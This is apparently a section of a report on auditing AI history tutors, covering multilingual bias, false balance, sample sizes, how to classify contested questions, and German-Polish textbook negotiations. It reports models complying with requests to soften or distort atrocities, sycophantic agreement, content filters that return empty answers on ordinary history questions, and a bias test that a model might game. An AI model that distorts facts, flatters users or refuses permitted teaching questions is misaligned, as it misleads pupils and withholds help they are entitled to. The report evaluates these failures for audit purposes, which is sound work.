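When the two researchers checked GPT-3.5's figures for the Israeli strikes against Arabic news reports, they found that the model had exaggerated the death tolls in both languages, so the lower figures were closer to the record than the Arabic ones. The reports matched the numbers in the database. The model had probably attached figures from bigger, more famous attacks to smaller ones. An audit that only compared the two languages would have found the gap but missed the exaggeration in both, so a review of an AI tutor must also include checking facts.

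GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test on GPT-4 with ten strikes from each conflict and again found lower numbers in the attackers' languages, but ten is a small sample and GPT-4 is now old too. The newer audits of inventions and of Romanian history suggest that later models' answers still depend on the language of the question, but they do not show that the death tolls are still off by a third.

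### Does the answer depend on the wording?

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer more than the language it is asked in. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistoricalMisinfo, a test covering 500 contested events of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries from 45 countries and regions. For each event, it includes a factual account and a distorted version that a government or movement promoted. In 1957, for example, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Urals and contaminated nearby villages, while Soviet officials kept silent or spoke of a small industrial accident.

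A language model turned each event into prompts in eleven formats, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five mid-sized models answered the prompts, and three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account. With neutral prompts, the share of answers that failed this test ranged from 10.6% (Grok-3-mini) to 31.6% (Mistral-7B). When the prompt asked for the distorted version, the range was 80.7% (GPT-4.1-mini) to 96.9% (Mistral-7B).

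The two sets of figures need to be read differently. One of the requests for distortion was along the lines of "write a post defending this country against false accusations". A model that complies is following an instruction, as it would for a pupil preparing one side of a school debate, so the figure does not measure how often it would mislead a pupil who asked in good faith. It does show that a tutor built on such a model would seldom object, which matters for pupils who have learned the distorted version at home and ask for help with an essay defending it.

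The neutral figures probably overstate distortion somewhat. The judges rated 16% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, and 25% of another model's, as mostly factual. Given a prompt that did not name Kyshtym but requested a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, one model made up a dam burst. That is a serious fault in a tutor, but it was a guess rather than a repetition of Soviet propaganda.

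The models endorsed the false version outright in only 0.8% to 4.2% of the failures. More often they softened the account or left out the worst facts. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". A pupil is less likely to notice this than a plain lie, and so is an auditor who checks only whether each sentence is true. The panel therefore needs a list of facts that an answer must contain as well as a list of errors. The textbook and fact-check formats were among the most accurate, while social media posts and museum labels were among the least. A tutor meant to be brief may have to either give longer answers or leave facts out.

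No professional historian helped compile HistoricalMisinfo. The team wrote both versions of each event from scholarly and archival sources, mostly in English or from Western academic literature, and seven countries account for 84% of the events. Five people checked 30 answers, and the AI judges agreed with the human majority 86% of the time. With so few answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 70% and 95%. The five models tested were also much weaker than the strongest available in 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a tutor running on a better model would perform.

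Milder wording can have a similar effect. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested models with questions about documented atrocities, adding phrases such as "give me both sides" or "this is purely academic". Failure rates rose from 13–20% for most configurations to 87–100% for the five worst affected. One user in the test wanted help removing the word "genocide" from the opening of a summary about Srebrenica and presenting the matter as an open question. Complying with such a request creates false balance, because it presents a well-established fact and its denial as equally credible. A conscientious pupil who has learned in class that every question has two sides might also write "give me both sides". The panel should therefore put each of its questions to the tutor in at least a neutral, a leading and a "both sides" version.

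### How many answers are enough?

Since a tutor can answer the same question differently each time, a panel that collects three answers in each language may see a gap that is pure luck, or miss a real one. How many it needs depends mostly on the size of the gap. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and ask for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does. If the tutor mentions some fact in a share p₁ of its answers in one language and p₂ in the other, the number of answers needed in each language is roughly

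n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a gap like Popov's, 85% against 48%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.137, or about 22 answers in each language, and a slightly more cautious version gives about 25. For 85% against 70%, a 15-point gap like that of the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont, the panel needs about 120 in each language. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

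Ten answers per language can reveal only very large gaps. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) ran a political scenario ten times in each condition and acknowledges this limit. It also used a stricter threshold than 5%, because a team that makes many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. A panel that tests twelve topics at once and divides the 5% threshold among them needs about 75% more answers, or roughly 44 and 210 per language in the two examples.

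All these numbers assume independent answers. Suppose the panel asks "What did the Home Army do in Lithuania?" 25 times in Lithuanian and 25 times in Polish. Each run is a fresh draw, so the answers are good evidence about that one question, but they are poor evidence about the topic because a different wording might have produced quite different answers. If the Lithuanian translation happened to contain a slightly harsher verb, it would affect all 25 Lithuanian answers, and the panel would report the effect of the verb as a difference between languages.

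Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r. Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and r measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (identical). Suppose r is 0.5, an invented but plausible figure, and the panel runs each prompt five times. The divisor is then 3, so to match 25 independent answers the panel needs 75 per language, from 15 different wordings. To match 120, it needs 360 per language, from 72 wordings. Running a single prompt 25 times would give about as much information as two independent answers.

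Popov's figures show how much it can matter whether repeated answers are treated as independent. The radio questions produced 825 answers in Russian, from 15 prompts put five times to each of eleven models. Guey and colleagues give a range of 34 to 39 points for the gap, which assumes that all 825 answers are independent. If the five runs of a prompt on the same model always agreed, they would count as only 165 independent answers, and the range would widen to about 31 to 43 points. Popov's gap would still be well above zero, but a gap of six points, such as Antonio Meucci's, might not be. The team's overall estimate of the language effect does allow for similarity among answers about the same invention, and it remains clearly above zero.

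A panel with a limited budget should therefore spend it on new wordings before extra runs, and its student members are the obvious people to write the wordings. It still needs to repeat some prompts a few times to see how much the answers would vary among thirty pupils who typed the same question. It should also check early that the answers are complete. In the invention audit, GLM-5.1 finished only about 23% of its answers within the length limit with its internal reasoning on, so the team had to switch the reasoning off and start that model again.

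## Separating settled facts from open disputes

Before anyone drafts, a panel has to decide which of its questions have an answer that pupils should learn and which it should present as disputes. It can't fault a tutor for naming Marconi as the only inventor of the radio unless it has decided that the credit is open, or for giving "both sides" of Srebrenica unless it has decided that the matter is settled. In schools, teachers usually make this decision, and *What is a controversial issue?* (2012) describes them as professionally accountable for it. An AI tutor's answers reflect such decisions thousands of times a day, often without anyone having made them deliberately.

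### Three tests for an open question

Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, proposed in 2008 that schools should teach a question as open only if people can reasonably hold opposing answers to it. He calls this the epistemic criterion. On this view, the number of people on each side is irrelevant. Schools exist partly to teach children to believe things because of the evidence, and a teacher who presents a question as undecided when the evidence has decided it teaches them to disregard that evidence.

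Warnick and Smith object that learning to be rational has several aspects, so a question's status alone cannot determine whether the teacher should endorse an answer or stay neutral. Pupils may learn the correct answer from a trusted adult and still be helpless against a clever bad argument. A defender of Hand can reply that a class may spend an hour on the bad argument, as long as the teacher doesn't pretend at the end that it holds up. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, rejects two of Hand's main arguments and keeps the test only for "momentous propositions", roughly those on which a wrong belief would matter a great deal. Hand's *Revisited* (2026) surveys the objections since 2008 and still defends the test. The test is hard for a bilateral commission to apply because somebody has to judge which views go against reason, and each delegation may suspect the other's historians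 of holding such views.

The political test avoids that judgement. A question is open if the public is divided over it, which polls, party programmes and parliamentary debates can show. But then any large and loud enough group can open a question, and a government can close one. For decades, Communist Poland's official line on Katyn left no public dispute to teach. The usual reply is to count only disagreements among reasonable citizens, meaning those who accept democracy and other people's equal rights. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. An example would be someone who respects everyone's rights and believes that the earth is six thousand years old. A school that needed this person's agreement could not teach geology.

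Under the values test, a question is open if facts alone can't answer it. Historians can use archives to establish how many people died in a war, but not whether the war was worth fighting. The test treats "Was slavery wrong?" as open because it is a question about values, yet no school should teach it that way. Defenders of the test can exempt values that the community shares, but this brings back the political test and its problems. The test also misses factual questions that remain open because the relevant documents burned.

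The tests differ most when experts agree but the public does not. The philosopher Emily Robertson, whose work the U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises, separates such cases from disputes that divide only experts and from those that divide everybody. When only the public is divided, Hand's test treats the question as settled, while the political test treats it as open. A panel could start by sorting its questions into Robertson's categories, because it can deal quickly with those on which all three tests give the same answer.

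### The Beutelsbach Consensus

German civics teachers have worked with a compromise between these tests for fifty years. In 1976, when rival schools of thought were fighting over the subject, the civic education agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg held a conference in Beutelsbach. The participants came close to agreeing on how to teach civics, though they did not agree on what to teach. Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, put a question mark in the title of the summary because it was only a proposal. *The Beutelsbach Consensus* (Reinhardt, 2016) recounts that the proposal became a generally accepted part of German civics teaching, and that East German teachers welcomed it after reunification.

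The Beutelsbach Consensus has three principles. Teachers may not overwhelm students, that is, catch them off guard to instil desirable opinions and so keep them from forming their own. Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear as controversial in class. And students should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways to influence it. Critics complained that the principles were purely formal. Wehling replies, in the text reproduced in Berufsbildung NRW's *Beutelsbacher Konsens*, that the aim was a minimal consensus, not a maximal one. Others thought the third principle encouraged selfishness. Reinhardt prefers a 1996 version in which students also see a problem from the position of those it affects and consider their share of responsibility for society.

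The second principle mentions scholarship and politics together and doesn't say what a teacher should do if only one of them is divided. German authorities have since set a limit on the principle. The federal ministry for education and family affairs, the BMBFSFJ, tells youth workers to show different perspectives except where someone calls human dignity, democracy or the rule of law into question. In August 2026 the federal and state agencies for civic education marked the Consensus's 50th anniversary with a campaign under the hashtag #NichtNeutral ("not neutral"). bpb's *50 Jahre Beutelsbacher Konsens* (2026), the federal agency's announcement, rejects the common belief that the Consensus obliges teachers to be neutral, but says that state civic education must not favour any party. A German teacher can therefore tell a class that equal rights are not negotiable, but cannot tell students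 how to vote.

The ban on overwhelming students matters for AI tutors because chatbots can shift opinions. University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* reports an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from an ordinary, a liberal or a conservative version of ChatGPT. Participants from both parties who used a biased version tended to move towards its bias. CAIS's *Prof. Hendrik Heuer on the Political Impact of AI Chatbots* (2025) describes larger experiments in which conversations with language models sometimes changed attitudes more than traditional election advertising did. Heuer stresses how much information the models' replies contain. A tutor could thus overwhelm a fifteen-year-old with a long, accurate and one-sided answer, even if nobody intended it.

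Reinhardt distinguishes four kinds of class. If the students already disagree, the teacher need only moderate, and if they are hostile to each other, the teacher enforces rules. If they all agree, the teacher has to introduce other views. If they are bored, the teacher may provoke them with an opinion and explain the tactic afterwards. A pupil alone with an AI tutor is like a class in which everyone agrees, so the tutor always has to supply the missing views. Language models tend to agree with the user instead (sycophancy), which *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) warns could trap people in an echo chamber. An AI tutor shouldn't use provocation, because the pupil may end the chat before the tutor explains the tactic.

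That work also bears on the third principle. It tested a chatbot based on a voting advice application, a questionnaire that matches people's views with those of parties, and participants without much political knowledge felt that they had learned a lot. They may have overestimated how much, but helping a pupil to compare programmes is clearly within the Consensus, while naming a party is not clearly so. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties when asked whom to vote for in Denmark. In *„Lass mal ChatGPT fragen“*, Marchhart and Schmutzer have Austrian pupils discover such effects for themselves by taking different political positions on one topic and writing prompts that push the chatbot towards each of them.

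### Four hard cases

| Question | Hand's test | Political test | Values test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Holocaust happen? | Settled | Open if enough people deny it | Settled |
| Was the Srebrenica massacre genocide? | Settled | Open in Bosnia and Serbia | Mostly settled |
| Who owns Dokdo/Takeshima? | Open | Settled within each country, open between them | Open |
| Should the state execute murderers? | Open | Open in the United States, closed in Germany | Open |

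Only the crude political test has difficulty classing the Holocaust as settled, because nobody can say how many deniers would make it contested. A tutor should state that it happened and show how historians know, from German documents, survivors' accounts, perpetrators' testimony in court and the remains of the camps. Presenting denial as a second opinion would be false balance. Refusing to discuss denial is also a mistake, because a pupil who pastes in an argument from a denier's video needs to see what is wrong with it. If a filter blocks the question, the pupil has only the video's explanation. Historians do still disagree about how and when in 1941 the Nazi leadership decided to murder all of Europe's Jews, and a tutor that treated every question about the Holocaust as closed would hide this disagreement.

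Whether a mass killing was genocide is largely a question of evidence, although the gravity of the accusation can make it look like a question of values. The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica, and both the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the International Court of Justice found that this was genocide. Some politicians still deny it, but their denial does not make the question open under Hand's test. The famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine is harder to classify. Historians agree that Soviet policy starved millions of people, but not on whether Stalin meant to destroy the Ukrainians as a nation. A tutor should state the deaths and the policy as facts and present only the intent as disputed. Otherwise doubt about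 the label can become doubt about the killing itself, much as in the softened accounts that Ortu and colleagues found.

The border case shows how badly the political test works across countries. South Koreans are not divided over the Dokdo islets, and few Japanese people publicly support the Korean claim, so the test would have schools in the two countries teach opposite answers as settled. If the panel counts both publics, the question is open, but calling it open takes a position, because South Korea's government says that no territorial dispute exists. Japan's government says the same about the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims. A tutor does better to split the question. It can state flatly, in both languages, that South Korea controls the islets, that Japan claims them, and that no international court has ruled. Then it can explain what each side relies on. Japan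 points to its use of the islets in the seventeenth century and its formal incorporation of them in 1905. Koreans cite older Korean records and answer that in 1905 Japan was already taking control of their country.

The death penalty is the easiest of the four to classify, at least in the United States. Germany's constitution abolished it, so German schools have less reason to present it as a current political choice. Under Hand's test, it is open in both countries if thoughtful people can still defend either answer. But the argument includes factual claims that a tutor shouldn't pass on as opinions. Supporters may say that executions deter murderers, and opponents may say that they don't. The US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing studies did not establish whether executions deter murder. Reporting that conclusion is more useful than giving each side a paragraph of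 equal length.

A tutor can also add an opinion to an answer about settled facts. *AIriskEval-edu* (2026) labels 1,639 explanations of school questions for five risks, including ideological bias. A language model wrote the explanations in the manner of eleven kinds of teacher. In one, the model, writing as a sarcastic teacher, correctly tells nine-year-olds that the Third Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from forcing people to house soldiers in peacetime. It then calls the amendment "an outdated restriction" that hinders military logistics, an opinion that a panel checking only the facts would let through.

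### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on contested topics, and both borrow from more than one of the tests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, told the models to describe significant views fairly, give more attention to those with better support, and say clearly that violations of basic human rights are wrong. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks it to hold back its own opinion where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if this is unwelcome, and the constitution explicitly rules out false balance. Anthropic's approach is close to Hand's test but adds differing values as a reason for restraint.

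Neither rule lists which questions are settled, so someone still has to decide whether the evidence on the Home Army is clear or ambiguous. If the panel doesn't, the answer will depend on the model's training. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, made a related request in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), asking companies to be clearer about the values they build in.

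The companies also test their own models for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI described an evaluation that uses about 500 prompts, from neutral to heavily slanted, and checks the answers for five faults, including giving the model's own political opinions, covering one side more fully and refusing without good reason. A month later Anthropic published a test that pairs a request for help arguing a left-wing position with a request for help arguing the opposing one, then compares the quality of the two answers. A Claude model did the grading and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed on 94% of the pairs. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues that outsiders can't tell how the companies built their tests, whether a model could game them or whether anyone has audited them. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, which addresses part of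 this criticism.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a variant of the paired design that would suit a bilateral panel better. Its prompts ask for help with an essay for or against a government's rules on campus speech, and vary only whether the government is Chinese, American or unnamed. A panel could use Poland and Lithuania instead and see whether the tutor helps to criticise one more readily than the other.

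### What outside tests found

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models and classified each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or presenting both sides. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab sells as conservative, did so in 50%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

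Thirty is the smallest number of answers per model that could produce all these percentages. If the *Post* used thirty, Claude's 43% has a margin of error of about 18 points. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of Arya, Claude and Grok could easily be due to chance.

Claude's result in the *Post*'s test doesn't contradict Anthropic's own result, because a model can help both sides equally well when each asks for help and still give a one-sided answer to a neutral question. The *Post*'s design is closer to classroom use, since a pupil normally asks a neutral question once and never sees what the model would have written for someone with the opposite view.

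Its scoring is flawed, though, because it rewards two-sided answers even when the question doesn't have two sides. When the models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that conquest could strengthen the economy. Gemini was rated the most balanced model in the test, but the UN Charter forbids such conquest, and a pupil who got the economic argument without this fact would have received false balance. The Decoder notes that on some of the topics right-leaning positions conflict with the scientific consensus or human rights. A panel should classify its questions first and reward two-sided answers only where the question is open.

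Outside tests also need a standard of comparison, which usually assumes a particular public. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compared ChatGPT's values with the average American's and found a worrying mismatch. The Copenhagen researchers used a Danish newspaper's quiz for the 2022 election. Neither standard would help Lithuania's ministry much in evaluating its tutor, so the ministry should perhaps make its own. Balanced answers can also be inaccurate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study of four leading chatbots in which nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

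To study refusals, Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025, asking each question three times and pressing up to five times for an answer. Most answered after one or two nudges. Gemini kept refusing on the ground that it has no political beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. This is good behaviour for a tutor, since students don't need to know which party a chatbot prefers. Gemini's later result in the *Post*'s test suggests that a model can decline to choose a side and still explain both.

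A refusal misleads a pupil who has asked about the topic rather than the model's opinion. *EducationQ* (2025) reports that, during the development of a test of models as teachers, two small OpenAI models repeatedly returned nothing when asked about political divisions during the Vietnam War, probably because of a content filter. Both models are old, but any model can have a filter, and a pupil who gets an empty answer learns that the subject is forbidden. A panel should count an empty answer to a history question as wrong.

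### When the panel disagrees about what is open

Delegations sometimes disagree about whether a question is open at all. One possible rule is to ask the side that wants it treated as open to name foreign historians who defend that side's answer in published work, with evidence the other delegations can check. This rule favours big countries, whose history attracts more foreign scholars, so if a side can't name any, that should only prompt a closer look.

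The Home Army question is easier to handle once the panel separates what happened from how to judge it. In June 1944 Lithuanian auxiliary police shot Polish villagers at Glinciszki, and a few days later a Home Army unit killed Lithuanian civilians in and around Dubingiai. Neither delegation can reasonably ask a tutor to omit either massacre or call it an allegation. The delegations may still disagree for years about how far such killings should define an army that also fought the German occupation.

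## Writing one account that both sides accept

Once a panel has decided which facts are settled, someone has to write them in words that both delegations will accept for teaching their own pupils. In the simplest procedure, one side criticises a passage and the other rewrites it. English historians used this procedure in the 1950s on a German schoolbook that Klett published in 1953. In *The Impact of Textbook Diplomacy*, Faure compares the 1953 edition's account of occupied Poland with the 1962 edition's.

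The 1953 book treated the conquest of Poland as a change in administrative boundaries. In its account, Germany enlarged East Prussia, extended the old province of Posen beyond Łódź, and regained its land connection to East Prussia. Poles from the annexed areas moved east, and German settlers from the Baltic and Bukovina took over land that had "become free", as if nobody had been driven off it. The 1962 edition said that the Germans deported the Poles ruthlessly, and that the Poles of central Poland had to work as slaves and live without any culture of their own.

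Faure considers this a real improvement, but objects that the new version blames Hitler alone for the policy. It also still describes the annexed provinces as joined to Germany "again", which makes the conquest sound like a return, and the settlers as people whom Germany had brought back, although Baltic German families had lived abroad for centuries. It does not mention the murder of Polish teachers and priests, or of Jews. The commission that asked for the changes was English and German, so no Polish historian was there to object.

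The example comes from a study of about 1970 by Robert Multhoff, the only one Faure knows of that set out to trace such changes in textbooks. It should be read with caution because Multhoff wrote for Eckert's institute, which was under pressure to justify its work, and he collected examples of improvement rather than a sample of books. In the nine years between the two editions, trials of Nazi criminals also taught West Germans a good deal about the occupation, so Klett might have changed some of the wording anyway.

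### From exchanged reviews to agreed wording

Klett's authors were free to accept or ignore the English advice, but when two delegations publish a text together, each has to agree to every sentence. They usually follow the consensus model, publishing only what all sides can accept and leaving out or softening the rest. Pingel's guidebook for the Georg Eckert Institute traces the model to the years after the First World War. It worked fairly well for disputes such as Canada's fear of American cultural dominance, or Spanish and Portuguese schoolbooks that treated the neighbouring country as a blank space on the map. The German-Polish commission applied it to much more painful disputes.

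In *Transnationale Wissenschafts- und Verhandlungskultur*, Strobel (2015) reconstructed those negotiations from archives and interviews with commission members. The 1972 recommendations went no further than the Second World War, and the commission did not agree on the period after 1945 until the autumn of 1975.

The members began by reviewing each other's schoolbooks. At the conference of April 1973 the Poles objected to the borders on West German maps and to descriptions of Poland as a Soviet satellite. Enno Meyer found that Polish books repeatedly referred to a German "drive to the east" and presented the West German army as the heir of the Wehrmacht. Criticism of a schoolbook was easier to bear than criticism of a colleague's research, although one of the books Meyer reviewed was by Marian Wojciechowski, a leading member of the Polish delegation. A joint working group then drew up ten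 topics for the post-war period. Wojciechowski presented them, to general amusement, as the "Ten Commandments".

Next, each delegation wrote an account of its own country since 1945. Eckert argued that each side understood its own affairs better than the other did. Each side then commented on the other's account. The Poles wanted more about West German militarism and territorial claims. The Germans wanted the Polish account to cover the Catholic Church, which put the Polish delegates in a difficult position at home. The members looked for whatever the two accounts had in common, turned it into joint text where they could, and postponed the rest. They could also print both views if they failed to agree, which reduced some of the pressure to reach agreement.

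In April 1975, after negotiating through the night in Braunschweig, the delegations had a complete text. On the last morning the Polish leaders withdrew their consent. The Germans suspected political pressure or a quarrel within the Polish delegation. The Polish files suggest that the leaders still considered the differences too great and hoped for a better text at a meeting in Poland.

That meeting took place in Warsaw in the autumn. The delegations sat separately and exchanged proposed wording by messenger. When they got stuck, the Poles suggested dividing the subject into nineteen parts, ticking off those everyone agreed on and setting the others aside. A Polish diplomat took part in the final talks. Gotthold Rhode, a German member, translated the result into Polish with two Polish colleagues, which was hard because the German was so convoluted. In April 1976 the commission edited all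 its recommendations into one document.

### Naming the removal of the Germans

Most Germans call the flight and removal of Germans from the east at the end of the war *Vertreibung*, literally "driving out". In April 1973 Wojciechowski asked for the word to be removed from West German schoolbooks because it was emotional and, in the Polish view, untrue. He complained that the books treated several different events as one and blamed Poles and Czechs. Other Polish members said the books left out the Poles the Germans had expelled during the war and exaggerated the number of Germans expelled after it. Eckert accepted that nobody could discuss 1945 without discussing 1939, but insisted that German books could not leave out something that had happened to millions of their readers' relatives.

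The commission settled the matter in Warsaw in October 1974 by describing several stages instead of choosing one name. The stages were evacuation and flight before the war ended, expulsion, forced resettlement under an agreement between the Allies, and later departures, often to join relatives. Władysław Markiewicz, the Polish chair, recalled thirty years later that the talks went on late into the night and that he proposed the term "forced resettlements".

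They called the second stage *Ausweisung*, a word an official might use for ordering a foreigner out of the country. English translators often write "expulsion" for both *Ausweisung* and *Vertreibung*, which hides what the delegations had argued about.

Both sides claimed to have won. The Poles told critics that the word *Vertreibung* did not appear, and the Germans that the text went further than any Polish schoolbook had. The Germans also got the term *Heimatvertriebene* ("people driven from their homeland"), but only as West Germany's name for these groups. The Poles got a statement that people in Poland saw expellees who proclaimed a right to their homeland as a centre of revisionism, meaning demands to change the border. The commission's members still disagreed about the word after agreeing on the text, and the argument resumed at a conference in Poznań in 1987.

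### What the commission left out

The history part has 26 recommendations, running from the ancient Slavs and Germans to the Warsaw Treaty of 1970. Mertineit, Hupka and Graßmann's *Die deutsch-polnischen Schulbuchempfehlungen* (1977) reproduces it in full. Many of the recommendations gave textbook authors useful material that their books lacked. They called for German books to cover the Polish workers without whom the Ruhr could not have built up its heavy industry, and to deal adequately with the Nazi attempt to wipe out Poland's educated class, and for Polish books to give more space to the German resistance.

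Recommendation 19 covers 1933 to 1939. It ends with Hitler determined on war and Poland forced to give up its independence or fight. It does not mention the pact of August 1939, in which Germany and the Soviet Union secretly divided eastern Europe between them, or the Soviet invasion of Poland that September. Katyn is missing as well. Officially this was because the recommendations covered only relations between Germans and Poles, but the commission did not apply this rule consistently. Recommendation 15, on the October Revolution, shows Russia in a favourable light by noting that Lenin and the Bolsheviks came out in favour of an independent Poland.

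The gap even shows in the commission's figures. According to recommendation 21, Poland had about 389,000 square kilometres in 1939 and 312,000 after the war, although it had gained about 104,000 from Germany and Danzig. It must therefore have lost

389,000 + 104,000 − 312,000 = 181,000 square kilometres

somewhere else. The Soviet Union had taken them, but none of the 26 recommendations mentions this.

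If the West Germans had insisted on including the pact, the Polish delegates could hardly have signed. The Soviet Union denied until 1989 that the secret agreement existed, and Poland's foreign ministry followed the talks closely. The two sides would probably have produced no joint text on the twentieth century, and so no agreed account of the German occupation. Printing both views would not have helped, because the Polish historians could not have published what many of them knew to be true. The commission did promise to hold conferences, starting in 1977, on the "numerous difficult problems" of 1933 to 1945, but it did not name those problems.

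The commission could show disagreement on older subjects with fairly little risk. Recommendation 4 explains that West German books often said Silesia left the Polish political community in 1163, while Polish books dated this to between 1325 and 1348, and that the two sides had different ideas of what held a medieval state together. On the Teutonic Order, the members found that Polish books stressed conquest and West German books stressed civilisation and missionary work. After a special conference in Toruń in 1974 failed to bring the two sides closer, the members listed the events that a book should cover and admitted that the subject needed more work. Strobel suspects that the Polish side needed one symbolic subject on which it had visibly refused to give way.

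### Two joint textbooks

The events of August 1939 are harder to leave out of a complete history of Europe than out of a recommendation. By the time two pairs of countries tried to write such a history, no author had to fear a communist censor.

The idea for the Franco-German textbook *Histoire/Geschichte* came from about 500 pupils who met in Berlin in January 2003 for the fortieth anniversary of the two countries' friendship treaty. They wanted a book with the same content in both countries, and the governments took up the proposal. A joint steering committee of officials and historians set the requirements. French and German authors, most of them teachers, wrote the text for the French publisher Nathan and the German publisher Klett. The first of the three volumes, on the period since 1945, appeared in 2006.

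The two language versions have the same chapters, and the authors added sections that compare French and German views. The authors disagreed more sharply over the role of the United States after 1945, which the French tended to judge more harshly, than over the wars between their two countries.

The four-volume German-Polish series *Europa – Unsere Geschichte* took longer to prepare. According to Dziewanowski-Stefańczyk, the project compared the Polish curriculum with those of all sixteen German states before anyone started writing. In 2010 its steering council and council of experts adopted guidelines for content and teaching method and submitted them to the standing conference of German education ministers. The German publisher, Eduversum, says in its concept description, *EUROPA*, that the concept is based on these guidelines and the state curricula. Eduversum and the Warsaw publisher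 WSiP joined in 2012, according to Porta Polonica, and the two governments shared the costs equally. Historians, teachers and publishers worked on the books in several stages, and Michael G. Müller and Robert Traba chaired the council of experts.

The Georg Eckert Institute describes the German and Polish editions as identical in content and design apart from the language. A shared text is stricter than a set of recommendations, which German and Polish authors could apply differently. If the national views differ, the difference has to be on the page, where pupils in both countries can see it. *Europa* (2020), the institute's page on the series, emphasises varied source material from which pupils should form their own judgements.

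Kąkolewski sees both series as products of decades of conversation between historians. The German-Polish dates support this, since the commission first met in 1972 and the first volume came out in 2016.

### Bland text, confident authors

Critics of the consensus model usually begin with its language. In recommendation 23 the commission explained Poland's transformation after 1945 partly by the "political predominance of the left-wing parties". A reader who did not already know that communists had taken power with Soviet backing would not learn it there. Strobel finds much of the post-war part cautious and roundabout, and judges that the Polish views come through more strongly than the German ones. So a text that both sides have signed may not be halfway between them. The side whose government is watching more closely may get more of what it wants, because everyone knows that its delegates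 cannot make concessions.

Pingel objects that recommendations of this kind read much like a schoolbook with a single interpretation and give teachers no help with the questions on which the two sides still disagree. Pupils learn an answer they can reproduce in a test, and they may not find out that anyone had to negotiate it. Faure adds that careful changes of wording may matter more to adults, who notice such nuances, than to the pupils the book is meant for.

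Still, Faure makes a good case for the recommendations. Textbook authors have to write about everything from ancient Egypt to the European Union, and few know much about Poland. The recommendations gave them the current state of research, approved by leading historians from both countries, so they could write about a dangerous subject without fear of embarrassing themselves. Studies from the 1980s found more Polish history in West German books after 1976, but that could also be due to the general improvement in relations or to the public argument about the recommendations, which drew attention to the subject.

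Faure contrasts this with Japan, which had no established textbook commission with China. All the Japanese junior high school books that the authorities approved in 1997 gave relatively high figures for the victims of the 1937 Nanjing massacre. Books published in 2005 generally gave no figure, and most replaced "massacre" with "incident". Faure thinks that authors had become afraid of being attacked from either side. This is plausible, but Japanese nationalists were campaigning hard in those years, and a commission might not have protected authors from them. Worried authors clearly also leave things out when there is no negotiation, so the fault is not limited to commissions.

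The joint textbook also corrected an imbalance in coverage that the two countries would not have fixed by arguing over single passages. Hans-Jürgen Bömelburg, the commission's German co-chair, said it was the first general history book to give central and eastern Europe as much space as western Europe, Notes from Poland reported.

### What an AI tutor can do with an agreed text

A panel can add an agreed text to the collection that the tutor searches and have the tutor cite the passages it uses. A pupil, a parent or a historian abroad can then look up the same paragraph, which partly replaces the shared page of a printed book.

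The panel can also use the text to test answers, including those the tutor gives without looking anything up. According to recommendation 17, about 60% voted for Germany and 40% for Poland in the Upper Silesian referendum of March 1921, and some 200,000 of the 1,185,000 votes came from people who had been born there and lived elsewhere in Germany. An answer that gives only the result favours the German side, and one that discusses the travelling voters without giving the result favours the Polish side. A tester can check for both facts in either language without judging the answer's tone.

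An agreed text is much less useful as the limit of what a tutor may discuss. A schoolbook's omissions are easy to miss, but a pupil talking to a tutor can ask what happened to the missing 181,000 square kilometres. If the system prompt limits the model to the 1976 recommendations, the model will have to refuse or guess. If the model may use its training, it will probably answer correctly, but no panel will have checked the answer, and the Polish and German answers may differ.

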